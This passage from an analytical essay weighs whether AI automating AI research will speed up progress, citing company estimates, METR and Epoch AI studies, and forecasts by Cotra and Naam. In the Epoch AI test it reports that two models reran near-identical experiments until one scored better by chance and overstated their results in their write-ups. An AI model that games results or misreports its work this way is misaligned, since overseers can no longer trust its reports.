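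A simple model shows why this balance matters. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double the ability of AI, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. Whether later doublings take more or less time depends on how much harder each one is than the one before.

| Each doubling is harder by | Months for the first four doublings | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Speeds up without limit within 48 months |
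| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

The top row has the same mathematical form as Stine's speed curve, and physical limits would interrupt it long before the end. Chip design behaved like the middle row. AI differs because the product could eventually do the research, whereas a design program only carried out engineers' decisions.

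The companies' own measurements show rapid change. In *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's figure depends on ratings by its own models.

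Neither number gives the overall speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time. It might do this by also helping people with the work they still lead, but experiments would still have to wait for chips.

METR used internal data to investigate whether AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) offers another explanation for the company's faster progress. OpenAI's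 models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same technique.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a training method by themselves. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips to match a recent human method it had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for its slower training. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method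 during training also fell short of it.

This is one test of one invention, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier. It still shows that the companies' percentages don't measure whether an agent can choose a good idea, carry it through and recognize when it has failed. An agent can complete many short tasks in a research project without being able to do this.

Davidson also notes that the feedback would be weaker if many algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. Some past progress in algorithms would then have depended on growth in compute, and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less. He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute changes little in that time. But he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

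### The strongest arguments on each side

Pachocki makes the best argument that AI will have a long run like computing's. He thinks the many abilities of AI models come mostly from one simple process, training a better predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, that process is like the transistor, a single component whose improvement benefited calculators, phones and networks without separate breakthroughs in each. Epoch AI expects the main trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030.

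Cautious forecasts of AI progress have also been too low, as most mistaken forecasts about computing were. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon the best model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she predicted 24. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but she considered her forecast much too low.

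Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the best case that the comparison misleads. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) checks forecasts based on benchmarks against data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that the same models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times shorter in OpenAI's real work than the benchmarks implied, and 41 times shorter in Google's. For the strongest models in September, the benchmarks implied almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes.

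Other evidence supports this. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

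How much this gap matters depends on whether the forecasts got the level or the rate wrong. If real work follows the same trend as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or three years at seven months each. The forecasts would then be early, as many were about personal computers. Naam argues that the rate is wrong too, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than forecast between June and October. He has shown that the forecast level was far too high, but his evidence about the rate is still weak. It covers four months at one company, and over a slightly longer period the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's agents completed doubled.

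A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on how ability is measured, is that nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute comes from rising spending, by Epoch AI's own figures. In computing's long run, the cost of each function fell faster than total spending rose. In that respect, training compute resembles the nuclear capacity of 1970 more than the transistor count of 1975. The price of a given level of performance is a better counterpart to Moore's law, and it has fallen faster than the price of transistors ever did. But that record covers only a few years, when spending on research and training was also rising rapidly, so it doesn't show how quickly prices would fall if that spending levelled off.
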